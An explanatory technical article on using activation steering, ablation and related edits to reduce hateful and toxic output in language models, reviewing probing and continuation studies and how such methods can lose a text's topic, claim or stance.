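# Steering language models away from hateful text, and what happens to its meaning

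## What steering against hate does, and what meaning it should keep

Activation steering changes a language model's output by altering the numbers the model computes as it generates text. It leaves the model's weights, the parameters set in training, unchanged. Researchers have used it to shift sentiment, writing style, truthfulness and the tendency to refuse requests. Steering against hateful language means finding a direction in the model's internal state that is associated with such language and pushing the state the opposite way during generation.

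Steering needs no retraining, and an operator can switch it off at any time. But hateful text usually expresses more than hate. A post that insults refugees may also contain a complaint about a council's housing policy, and steering that removes the insult may remove the complaint too.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a running sum. Each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, by look-up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and in every layer two blocks add something to it. The attention block gathers information from earlier positions in the text, so that "bank" after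 "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" after "savings". The feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately and adds its own output. In symbols, with x for the vector at one position:

x_mid = x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and position is an activation, which is what most steering methods change. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function then converts the scores into probabilities, the software draws the next token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

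Every block adds its output to a running sum, so anyone who can run the model on their own machine can add another term. The later layers take the altered sum as input, so the change affects the probabilities of the next token.

### The steering vector and its subtraction

The method assumes that a concept such as toxicity corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the model's activation space. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) call this the linear representation hypothesis in *From Weights to Activations*, and they do not claim it holds for every concept, layer or model. Steering requires only enough linear structure for an added vector to have a predictable effect.

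A beginners' guide on the forum LessWrong, *Implementing activation steering*, gives the simplest case. Run the model on the word "Love", run it on "Hate", and subtract one activation from the other. Adding the difference while the model processes "I hate the world" moves the internal representation towards "I love the world". A single pair of words also carries accidents of those two words, so most researchers average over many texts. They record the activations of a chosen layer on a set of toxic texts and on a set of non-toxic texts, and take the difference of the two means:

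v = mean activation on toxic texts − mean activation on non-toxic texts

During generation they subtract a multiple of it from each activation h:

h' = h − αv

The number α is the steering strength. When α is zero, the model behaves as before. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as x + αd, where d points towards a behaviour the user wants to induce. To suppress a behaviour, the user subtracts αd instead.

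Using the formula also requires choosing a layer and the tokens at which to add the vector. The LessWrong guide adds it at every token of the new text, though it could be added at only the first or the last. The vector's length also affects the size of the push. Some implementations scale the vector to length one, so that α alone sets the size, while others keep its original length. A strength of 4 in one study may therefore be a gentler push than a strength of 1 in another.

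*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) substantially modifies the basic recipe. The researchers steer a small set of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) rather than the full residual stream. They multiply each head's vector by the standard deviation of that head's activations, so that the change fits the head's normal range. In one variant, they build a new vector for each input from the most similar examples in their data, because toxic language takes many forms and one average over all of them may be too coarse.

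Ablation is the main alternative to subtraction. Where subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With u for the vector v scaled to length one, and h·u for the amount of h that lies along it:

h' = h − (h·u)u

To see how subtraction and ablation differ, suppose each activation has only two numbers, the first for toxicity and the second for everything else, and αv is (2, 0). Subtraction moves a toxic sentence from (3, 5) to (1, 5), while ablation moves it to (0, 5). Ablation leaves a harmless sentence at (0, 5) unchanged, but subtraction moves it to (−2, 5), where the model's activations for ordinary text may never fall.

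Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, use a graded version that covers several directions at once: h' = h − βPh, where P picks out the part of h inside a "toxic subspace" and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that part to remove. They find the subspace from gradients, which measure how sensitive the probability of a toxic token is to small changes in the activation, and not from differences of means. They also prove that an activation with no component in the subspace passes through unchanged. The proof is sound but it is geometry. It protects a neutral sentence about refugees only if the model represents that sentence with nothing along the toxic directions, and no theorem settles that. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, offer another way to choose what to remove.)

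A falling toxicity score does not prove that the vector did what the formula suggests, because output that has broken down is often no longer toxic either. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which "toxicity" means poisonous proteins. Adding the toxic direction at all layers and ablating it should have opposite effects, yet both cut measured toxicity sharply and lowered the quality of the generated sequences.

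### Steering beside the older methods

Developers have other ways to make a model less hateful, and *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) sorts them by where they act. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on clean examples or human preferences. Its effect is lasting and broad, but it requires data and computing power and can damage unrelated abilities. Prompting changes only the input and needs almost no extra resources, though An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, point out that a model can appear to follow an instruction while its text lacks the requested property. Decoding-time filtering uses an auxiliary detector or word statistics to lower the scores of toxic candidates for the next token. Singh and colleagues object that this leaves the internal source of the toxicity in place. An and colleagues,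 who propose a decoding-time method, argue that activation steering needs a fresh choice of layer for each architecture and may harm fluency or reasoning. Ostermann and colleagues credit steering with high specificity, efficiency and easy reversal, but with weaker guarantees overall. The first open problem they list is in tension with that specificity, because models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so a push against one can move others.

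### Hate speech and toxicity

Hate speech here means language that attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, with or without slurs. Toxicity is a broader category, and the best-known tool for measuring it is Google's Perspective API, which gives a text a toxicity score. Perspective's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also has separate scores for profanity, insults, threats and identity attacks, but studies of steering commonly report a single toxicity score.

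Two invented sentences show why the distinction matters:

- "Refugees are unclean by nature and do not belong among decent families."
- "I passed the fucking exam and I'm so damn happy."

The sentence about refugees is hate speech in polite vocabulary, while the one about the exam expresses joy and demeans nobody. A classifier that learned toxicity largely from rude comments has stronger cues in the exam sentence, so it can flag that one and miss the hate speech.

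In *Detoxifying Text with MARCO*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) used Perspective to score quotations that people had posted to a blog about microaggressions (everyday slights against members of a group) and Reddit posts that a majority of annotators had marked as offensive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quotations averaged only 0.27 to 0.29 and the Reddit posts 0.34 to 0.35, while a collection of more openly hateful sentences averaged 0.56 to 0.58. The figures do not give a miss rate for hate, because not every microaggression is hate speech and Perspective has changed since 2022, but they do show that a low score is weak evidence that a text is harmless. Harmless text can also be scored as more toxic than it is. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported a 32% probability of toxicity for a harmless sentence beginning "As a Black woman" and 3% for the same sentence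 with "French man".

An and colleagues treat toxicity, like reading level and politeness, as a property of how a model writes rather than what it writes about. That fits the exam sentence well, since removing two words leaves its message intact, but it fits the refugee sentence poorly because the hostility is the message. A steering vector that captures only how a model writes could leave the refugee sentence almost unchanged, while one that captures the message may well also capture part of the subject.

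### Three tasks, one of them with an original

Most experiments on steering against toxicity give the model the opening of a sentence as a prompt and score its continuation. The prompts usually come from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes it as 100,000 English prompts from the web with Perspective scores attached. The dataset popularized two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among several continuations of each prompt, averaged across prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation counts as toxic.

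Later studies use the same prompts but measure toxicity differently. *GAPS* (2026) samples ten continuations per prompt and reports the toxicity rate, which is the fraction that a classifier labels toxic. Singh and colleagues let the model write 20 tokens and average the classifier's scores. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. If a model produces exactly one toxic continuation in ten for every prompt, its toxicity rate is 10%, but its toxicity probability over the same samples is 100% because every prompt produced at least one toxic continuation.

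Answering a request is a different task. If a user asks for a short history of anti-immigrant propaganda, the model can answer accurately, answer falsely, or refuse needlessly. Evaluators can check whether the answer is on topic and correct, but there is still no earlier text whose meaning it should keep.

The question of whether meaning was kept has a definite answer only in rewriting and summarising, where a reader can compare the output with an original. Hallinan and colleagues say that a rewrite has to keep the non-toxic meaning of its source, whereas any non-toxic text will do as a continuation. A model that responds to every hateful text with remarks about the weather would therefore do very well at continuation but be useless for rewriting. Researchers also have parallel data for rewriting, such as ParaDetox, which contains more than 10,000 English pairs of a toxic sentence and a neutral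 paraphrase.

### Topic, claim and stance

"Meaning" is too coarse a word for that comparison, because a text can keep one part of its meaning and lose another. Topic is what the text is about. Claim is what it asserts to be the case. Stance is the writer's attitude, for or against. Take this invented post:

*"The council housed forty refugee families on our street without asking anyone. It should never have let those parasites in."*

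The topic is the housing of refugees. The claim is that the council housed forty families and consulted nobody. The stance is opposition to the council's decision. The hate lies in "those parasites". A good rewrite removes that phrase and keeps the rest, and there are at least three ways to fail:

| Rewrite | Topic | Claim | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council housed forty refugee families on our street without asking anyone, and it should not have done so. | kept | kept | kept |
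| The council made a decision about our street without asking anyone, and it should not have done so. | lost | partly lost | kept |
| The council housed some refugee families on our street after asking residents, and it should not have done so. | kept | changed | kept |
| The council housed forty refugee families on our street without asking anyone, and I am glad it did. | kept | kept | reversed |

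All four rewrites are fluent and free of insult, so toxicity and fluency scores would give little reason to prefer the first. Some readers will dislike the stance it keeps, but opposing a housing decision does not by itself demean anyone. A tool that changed that opposition to approval without saying so would misrepresent the writer's view.

The scheme fails when the claim itself is hateful, as in "Refugees are unclean by nature", because no rewrite can keep the claim and remove the hate. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that toxic and non-toxic meaning are generally hard to separate, and one of their examples shows what can go wrong. Their system, which replaces words rather than steering activations, received a complaint about living somewhere with "so many black people around" and deleted "black". The result is inoffensive, but it expresses a grievance about crowding that the original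 writer never had. A cleaned-up paraphrase of such a sentence is less faithful than a summary that attributes the view ("the writer objects to having Black neighbours") and less honest than a refusal to paraphrase.

### What the usual measures measure

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, or labels it toxic or not. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls Perspective API the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many recent studies already use classifiers that researchers can run themselves, such as Detoxify or versions of the language model RoBERTa. Scores from different classifiers are not interchangeable.

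Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually indicate more natural writing. Studies use it in two ways that are easy to confuse, and *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses both. It tests how well the steered model still predicts 20,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and it uses a separate model, Mistral-7B, to score the text that the steered model generates. Perplexity on Wikipedia can stay flat while the output on toxic prompts gets worse, because the Wikipedia sentences are nothing like those prompts. The paper also uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, to check general knowledge, but a model can do well on all of these measures and still leave out a claim made in the source text.

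Embedding similarity turns the source and the output into vectors and measures how close they are. BERTScore, a common variant, compares the two texts token by token. As Hallinan and colleagues note, BERTScore cannot restrict the comparison to the non-toxic content, so a rewrite also scores higher for keeping what it should have removed.

A model judge is a second language model that rates outputs according to written instructions. An and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as one. A judge can rate topic, claim and stance separately if the experimenter asks it to, but its ratings are subject to its own errors and biases. Dan and colleagues still regard human ratings of toxicity, content preservation and fluency as the final test, and as the way to check whether the automatic measures can be trusted.

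## Probing studies: how far hate can be separated from topic inside the model

Toxicity scores and human ratings assess finished text, while probing examines the activations that produce it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is toxic, from a model's activations. Steering can remove hostility without changing the subject only if the activations represent the two separately, and probes are the main tool for testing this.

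### Reading toxicity from an activation

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) contains a typical recipe. The researchers gave a language model toxic prompts from a collection of online comments and let it write up to 64 tokens in response to each. At each of the model's 34 layers they averaged the activations over the tokens of the response, which gave them one vector per layer. A separate toxicity classifier scored the response, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations of a layer:

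probability that the text is toxic = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

The list w is a direction in activation space, so researchers can steer with it as they would with a difference of means. The probe also learns any errors in its training labels. If the classifier that supplies the labels rates "Refugees are unclean by nature" as harmless, the probe learns to do the same.

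### What a successful probe leaves open

High probe accuracy shows that a simple rule can read toxicity off the activations, but not that the model uses this information to choose its next word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message and then describes what the platform did about it. A model may represent the quotation as toxic and still predict the harmless word "removed".

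They tested the difference on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They broke part of its computation into features, each active on only a few kinds of text, and traced which features raised the probe's score and which supported the next token. Removing the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and did not change the next token for any prompt. Removing the features that fed only the next token changed that token for every prompt and left the average score at 101.8. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern.

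The split partly results from how the researchers chose the features, because they picked each set for contributing to one result and not the other. They also looked only at the most likely next token, and changes too small to alter it could still add up over a paragraph. Some features contributed to both results, and removing those lowered the score by 66 points and changed the token in 38% of cases. A toxicity probe is therefore related to what the model writes, but a large part of what it measures may have no effect on the next word.

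Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, ran a test closer to the practical question. A feed-forward block computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in its weights:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are fixed, while the coefficients m depend on the input text. The researchers trained a toxicity probe that was right more than 94% of the time and ranked the vectors by how closely they pointed in the probe's direction. They switched off the top 500 while the models continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B.

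Duan and colleagues explain this by the signs of the coefficients. A vector that points away from toxicity adds to it when its coefficient is negative, and they found that the words closest to the negatives of several "non-toxic" vectors were mostly profanity. The remaining vectors can therefore replace what the deleted ones supplied. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that 500 vectors are a small part of either network and toxicity is spread over many more. Under either explanation, the probe was a poor guide to which parts to delete, despite its 94% accuracy.

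Steering the same part of the network may also work in one model and fail in another. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) found that subtracting a toxic direction worked best at the inputs to the attention blocks in GPT-2, but had almost no effect there in an 8-billion-parameter model.

### How much of the signal is topic

A probe can also score well by detecting something that merely correlates with toxicity. If most of the toxic texts in a dataset are about immigration and most of the harmless ones are about cooking, a probe that detects immigration will look like a good toxicity probe.

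In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) measured how accurately probes could separate toxic from non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. They counted a prompt as toxic if its published score was at least 0.5 and as non-toxic if it was at most 0.25, and dropped the rest. They balanced the two classes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their probes were small neural networks, which can pick up patterns that a linear rule misses. Using the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes identified toxic prompts with 86.8% accuracy.

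To measure how well topic alone predicts toxicity, the researchers converted the prompts to sentence embeddings and grouped similar ones into 20 clusters, which they treated as topics. Topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. The best guess for every prompt in a cluster is the cluster's more common label. If a share q of the prompts in a cluster are toxic, that guess is right for a share max(q, 1 − q) of them, so a cluster that is 90% toxic gives 90% accuracy and an evenly mixed one gives 50%. The accuracy available from topic is the average over all clusters, weighted by size.

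As long as the topic stays fully readable in the activations, a probe can use it to predict toxicity with about 71% accuracy on prompts like these. An erasure method that lowered the probe's accuracy to 50% would therefore have to destroy information about the topic.

The floor depends on the prompts and not on the model, since neither the clusters nor the labels use Qwen's activations. It would be 50% in a dataset where every topic had equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts. It may overstate the role of subject matter, because sentence embeddings also reflect tone, so a cluster of angry prompts would count as a topic. But 20 clusters are coarse, and finer ones might predict toxicity better. Training and testing probes within a single topic would be a cleaner test of the model, because the probes could not use differences in topic to predict toxicity.

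Simai and colleagues tested the effect of such a mixture on artificial data. Each data point had three hidden numbers for its content and a label to erase. The researchers made the label depend on the first number and varied the strength of the link from none to complete. At every setting, their method hid the label so well that probes did no better than chance, and the two unrelated numbers survived almost intact. The first number became harder to recover as its link to the label grew, because a probe could have used it to predict the label. If the label stands for hate and the first number for mention of refugees, an eraser has to discard more information about whether a text mentions refugees the more such mentions are confined to hateful texts.

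The simulation also shows that a probe that checks only the label can miss damage to the content. When the researchers switched the label instead of erasing it, a probe classified every converted point as the new class, however strong the link. Because they had built the data themselves, they could compute the correct answer and measure the error against it. That error grew from 0.011 to 0.206 as the link strengthened, still far below the error of about 1.5 from leaving the point alone.

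### Toxicity that survives steering

Output can become milder while the activations still carry all the information about toxicity. Many steering methods are affine, which means that they multiply the activation by a fixed matrix A and add a fixed vector c:

h' = Ah + c

If A has an inverse, anyone who knows A and c can recover the original activation exactly:

h = A⁻¹(h' − c)

Subtracting a steering vector is the simplest case. The matrix leaves h unchanged and c equals −αv, so adding αv back undoes the change. Ablation has no inverse because it removes the entire component of h along one direction. Toxicity may still be detectable from other directions or through nonlinear patterns.

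Simai and colleagues trained new probes on steered activations, then inverted each method where they could and trained the probes again. They compared activation addition, which adds a fixed vector, with mean matching, which moves the average of one class onto the average of the other, and with MiMiC, which also matches the spread of the two classes. Probes detected toxicity with 100% accuracy after activation addition and 99.2% after mean matching, compared with 86.8% on untouched activations, probably because the shift itself marks the activations it moved. MiMiC lowered accuracy to 71.3%, but inverting it brought accuracy back up to 84.9%.

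Their own method uses a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses an activation into 512 numbers, and training penalises any statistical dependence between these numbers and the toxicity label. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the numbers plus a label, so supplying the label "non-toxic" produces a detoxified version. Probes still reached 77.1% on the rebuilt activations, but the compression cannot be inverted to raise that figure.

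The rebuilt activations were useless for writing, however. Perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807, and rebuilding without changing the label did similar damage. For generation, the researchers therefore keep the original activation and add only the difference between two rebuilt versions:

h' = h + β[d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)]

Here e is the encoder, d is the decoder and β is the steering strength. This version is the one used for steering, and it produces readable text. However, the sum still includes the original activation, so the 77.1% does not apply and the evidence of erasure is weaker.

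The researchers compared the methods on 1,000 prompts, with continuations of 20 tokens. They chose strengths at which the continuations were about equally similar to their prompts, as measured by sentence embeddings:

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Activation addition, weak | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| MiMiC, weak | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
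| Autoencoder, weak | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation addition, strong | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| MiMiC, strong | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Autoencoder, strong | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

At the weak setting, the autoencoder removes more than half of the toxicity and raises perplexity by 11%. At the strong setting, it removes 89%, but perplexity doubles and similarity to the prompt falls by about a third. Some of this apparent damage comes from the way it was measured. The unsteered model wrote the baseline text by always choosing its most likely token, and the same model scored the text, so almost any change would raise perplexity. Repeating an insult from the prompt also raises similarity, and steering is meant to remove that kind of repetition.

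The results of a separate check on the activations are harder to dismiss. A probe trained to recognise the 20 topics was right 52.0% of the time before steering, 41.7% after MiMiC, 40.1% after activation addition and 44.8% after the activation was replaced with the autoencoder's version. After each of these three methods, a toxicity probe classified more than 92% of toxic activations as non-toxic. Mean matching kept topic accuracy at 47.9%, but the toxicity probe classified only 79.5% of toxic activations as non-toxic. None of the methods removed nearly all the toxicity without making the topic harder for the probe to identify.

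In one example that Simai and colleagues selected, the prompt is about a man who leaked something because he thought it was "garbage". Without steering, the model calls him a traitor, while with steering it writes that he has a responsibility to the public. The steered text stays on the subject but loses the accusation as well as the insult.

The place where they steered also limits what a fixed vector can do. They changed the last activation before the output, which the model multiplies by a matrix W to get a score for each token. Subtracting αv there gives

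W(h − αv) = Wh − αWv

and the term αWv is the same at every step. The vector lowers the scores of some tokens and raises those of others by fixed amounts, whatever the sentence is about, much as a decoding-time word list would. It cannot distinguish a slur in an attack from the same slur in a news report about the attack. Steering at an earlier layer is less rigid because later layers still combine the change with the context, and the autoencoder's change depends on h.

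### Removing a toxic subspace

After deleting single vectors had achieved so little, Duan and colleagues looked for a small set of toxic directions shared by many layers. They start from a model of what a feed-forward block puts out for a toxic sentence and for its non-toxic partner:

toxic sentence = stopwords + toxic part + context + noise

non-toxic partner = stopwords + context + noise

Stopwords are common function words such as "the", and context is the content that the two sentences share. Subtracting the partner cancels the context and leaves the toxic part, plus some noise and a small difference in stopwords. This works only if the two sentences have the same context. The model also assumes that toxic and context directions are orthogonal (at right angles), so that removing one leaves the other untouched. Assuming this means assuming that hate and topic can be separated, which is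 the question at issue.

Their method, GLOSS, starts from the differences between 500 pairs of sentences. In each layer it finds the directions along which these differences vary most. It looks up the vocabulary words closest to each direction and scores the direction by how many of them are on a list of bad words. This ranking matters because the top directions in the middle layers correspond to profanity, while many in the lowest and highest layers do not. GLOSS keeps the directions that score well above average and condenses them into one subspace of 5 to 14 dimensions, less than 0.5% of the model's activation space. With P for the projection onto that subspace, it changes the output weights W of the feed-forward blocks in a chosen range of layers:

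W' = (I − P)W

This is a permanent edit to the weights and not activation steering in the strict sense. The effect on a block's output is the same as ablating the subspace from it at every token, so the results also bear on ablation. The table gives values before and after the edit, with toxicity measured on RealToxicityPrompts and on PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection with longer prompts:

| Model | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, PolygloToxicityPrompts | Perplexity | Consistency |
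|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 → 0.253 | 0.614 → 0.134 | 10.60 → 11.38 | 0.436 → 0.417 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 → 0.214 | 0.552 → 0.242 | 9.67 → 10.14 | 0.486 → 0.378 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 → 0.245 | 0.643 → 0.161 | 9.71 → 11.16 | 0.389 → 0.339 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 → 0.228 | 0.459 → 0.215 | 15.76 → 17.37 | 0.364 → 0.358 |

Toxicity falls by roughly half on the first set of prompts and by 53% to 78% on the second, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rises by 5% to 15%. As a control, Duan and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. Toxicity barely changed (0.462 on RealToxicityPrompts for Qwen3-8B), so the effect depends on which directions are removed. A simpler method, in which the model checks its own output, reduced toxicity about as much on Qwen3-8B, to 0.243 and 0.142 on the two sets, with almost no change in perplexity, although it may end in a refusal.

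Of these measures, consistency comes closest to testing whether the output stays on topic. It compares the output's words with those of a Wikipedia text on the prompt's subject. Consistency barely changes for Gemma-2-9B but drops by 22% for Qwen3-14B.

That loss could come from the directions themselves. In Llama-3.1-8B, the words closest to the second toxic direction include "male" and "female" alongside sexual terms, and in GPT-J they include "males" and "females". Removing such a direction may weaken ordinary sentences about men and women. GLOSS ranks directions by a list of bad words, so it would also tend to miss a direction for polite contempt. Duan and colleagues note that a classifier or a measure of implicit bias could replace the list.

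In one of their examples, the edit changes the subject. The prompt quotes a woman who says that a man "shoved his hand", and five of the six unedited models continue with a sexual assault. After the edit, five of the six describe him reaching for her wallet, phone or purse. For GPT-J the toxicity score drops from 0.973 to 0.008, which counts as a success. But a report of an assault is not hateful, and the edit has turned an allegation of assault into one of attempted theft.

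### The choice of neutral texts

A toxic direction can include mention of a group simply because of the texts a researcher chose. For example, an invented model might have activations with only two numbers, one for hostility and one for mention of refugees. The toxic training texts attack refugees and average (2, 2). The neutral texts are about cooking and the weather and average (0, 0). The toxic direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 2), which points equally towards hostility and mention of refugees.

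Ablating that direction also changes a legitimate sentence about refugees, such as "The council housed forty refugee families," represented by h = (0, 2). Scaled to length one, the direction is u = (1, 1)/√2. The sentence's component along it is h·u = √2, so ablation subtracts √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) and leaves (−1, 1). This halves the refugee value from 2 to 1 and lowers the hostility value from 0 to −1, even though the sentence had no hostility to remove.

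Suppose instead that the neutral texts also mention refugees and average (0, 2). The difference is then (2, 0), pure hostility, and the legitimate sentence has nothing along it. The table compares the two choices:

| Text | Before | After, neutral texts on other subjects | After, neutral texts on refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on refugees | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Legitimate sentence about refugees | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
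| Insult that mentions no group | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The mismatched direction does worse on all three. It removes the mention of refugees from the attack, damages the legitimate sentence and leaves half the hostility in the insult. An evaluator who tested it only on attacks against refugees would see hostility fall to zero and find nothing wrong.

Matching does not cure plain subtraction, which would still push the legitimate sentence to a hostility of −2.

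Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found the same effect in a real model, though they studied general concepts instead of hate and steered the model to add a concept. They built steering vectors from two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The lopsided set produced a mean-difference vector that pointed largely towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1 would mean the same direction). The steering score, which combines presence of the concept, relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. Their own method keeps the directions along which examples of the target concept vary and suppresses those along which the other concepts vary too. It scored 0.543 without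 topic labels.

The texts being compared can differ by accident in more than topic. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. The tightest control is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects, so that anything about chefs cancels out.

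Researchers without matched texts often compare examples of a behaviour with the whole dataset, a shortcut that *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. For hate speech, this shortcut is close to the mismatched case above, because general text mentions the targeted groups far less often than text attacking them does.

Labeling errors can also undo the matching. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models as hate speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups. All four scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A researcher who sorted training texts with either of these two models would put some attacks on women into the neutral set, and the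 steering vector would be built with that hostility counted as neutral.

Matching on the group protects the topic of a sentence but not necessarily its stance. Suppose the example has a third number for opposition to a policy. If the hateful texts average (2, 2, 2) and the neutral texts, which only describe refugees, average (0, 2, 0), the difference is (2, 0, 2). Ablating it turns a civil objection to the council's decision at (0, 2, 2) into (−1, 2, 1). The number for refugees is unchanged, but the number for opposition is halved. To protect the stance, the neutral set has to include civil objections too.

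Parallel data such as ParaDetox come closest to separating hostility from content, because a neutral paraphrase should keep the claim and stance of its toxic partner. When the claim itself is hateful, no such paraphrase exists, so the two sentences differ in both claim and hostility.

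## Continuation experiments: how much toxic and hateful output falls

Most of the evidence on steering comes from the text a model writes rather than from probes of its representations. In a continuation experiment, researchers compare the toxicity of a model's continuations with and without steering. They also check whether steering raises perplexity and sometimes whether it lowers MMLU scores.

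The methods differ mainly in what they change: individual neurons, attention heads, whole layers, or the activations of every layer in turn.

### Turning down neurons

A neuron that responds more strongly to toxic sentences than to harmless ones may help to produce toxic text. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) based their AURA method on this idea. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments through a model and recorded each neuron's highest value in each comment, counting each output of a linear layer outside the attention blocks as a neuron. They then scored each neuron as a toxicity detector by its AUROC, the probability that its recorded value is higher for a random toxic comment than for a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

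AURA multiplies the output of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

a = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron that scores 0.5 keeps its full output, one that scores 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector outputs zero. The rule has no strength setting for the operator to tune. Scaling a neuron's output is the same as scaling one row of the weights, so a developer can also make the change permanent by editing the weights.

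The researchers tested AURA on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt and a RoBERTa classifier in place of Perspective. They also reported results separately for prompts that were already toxic and for the rest:

| Model | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.382 → 0.289 | 0.751 → 0.679 | 0.282 → 0.183 | 29.07 → 28.11 |
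| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 0.737 → 0.522 | 0.286 → 0.087 | 9.00 → 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 0.746 → 0.621 | 0.299 → 0.140 | 7.39 → 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 0.698 → 0.528 | 0.233 → 0.094 | 5.98 → 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 → 0.240 | 0.751 → 0.615 | 0.294 → 0.138 | 5.72 → 5.98 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.379 → 0.218 | 0.746 → 0.572 | 0.280 → 0.122 | 5.98 → 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 0.738 → 0.486 | 0.283 → 0.088 | 6.24 → 6.96 |

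Mistral has the best overall result, with toxicity falling by a factor of 2.2. On toxic prompts, its score falls by only a third. The averages imply that only about a fifth of the prompts were toxic, so the overall figure mostly reflects prompts that seldom led to toxic text even without steering.

To test whether weakening thousands of neurons reduces toxicity merely by weakening the model, Suau and colleagues damped random sets of neurons in MPT-7B. Perplexity rose and toxicity barely changed, so the effect depends on which neurons they choose. Switching off every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 in the same model pushed perplexity above 1,000. Halving the output of a carefully chosen number of neurons cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for AURA, but raised perplexity by 0.92 rather than 0.34.

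Damping neurons with AURA is not always gentler than switching them off. In Mistral-7B, switching off the best number of neurons brought toxicity down to 0.103, with slightly lower perplexity than under AURA. In Llama 2, switching neurons off also reduced toxicity further than AURA, but it lowered the average score on common-sense tests by four points, while AURA left that score unchanged. AURA's clearest advantage is that it doesn't require a search for the best number of neurons in each model.

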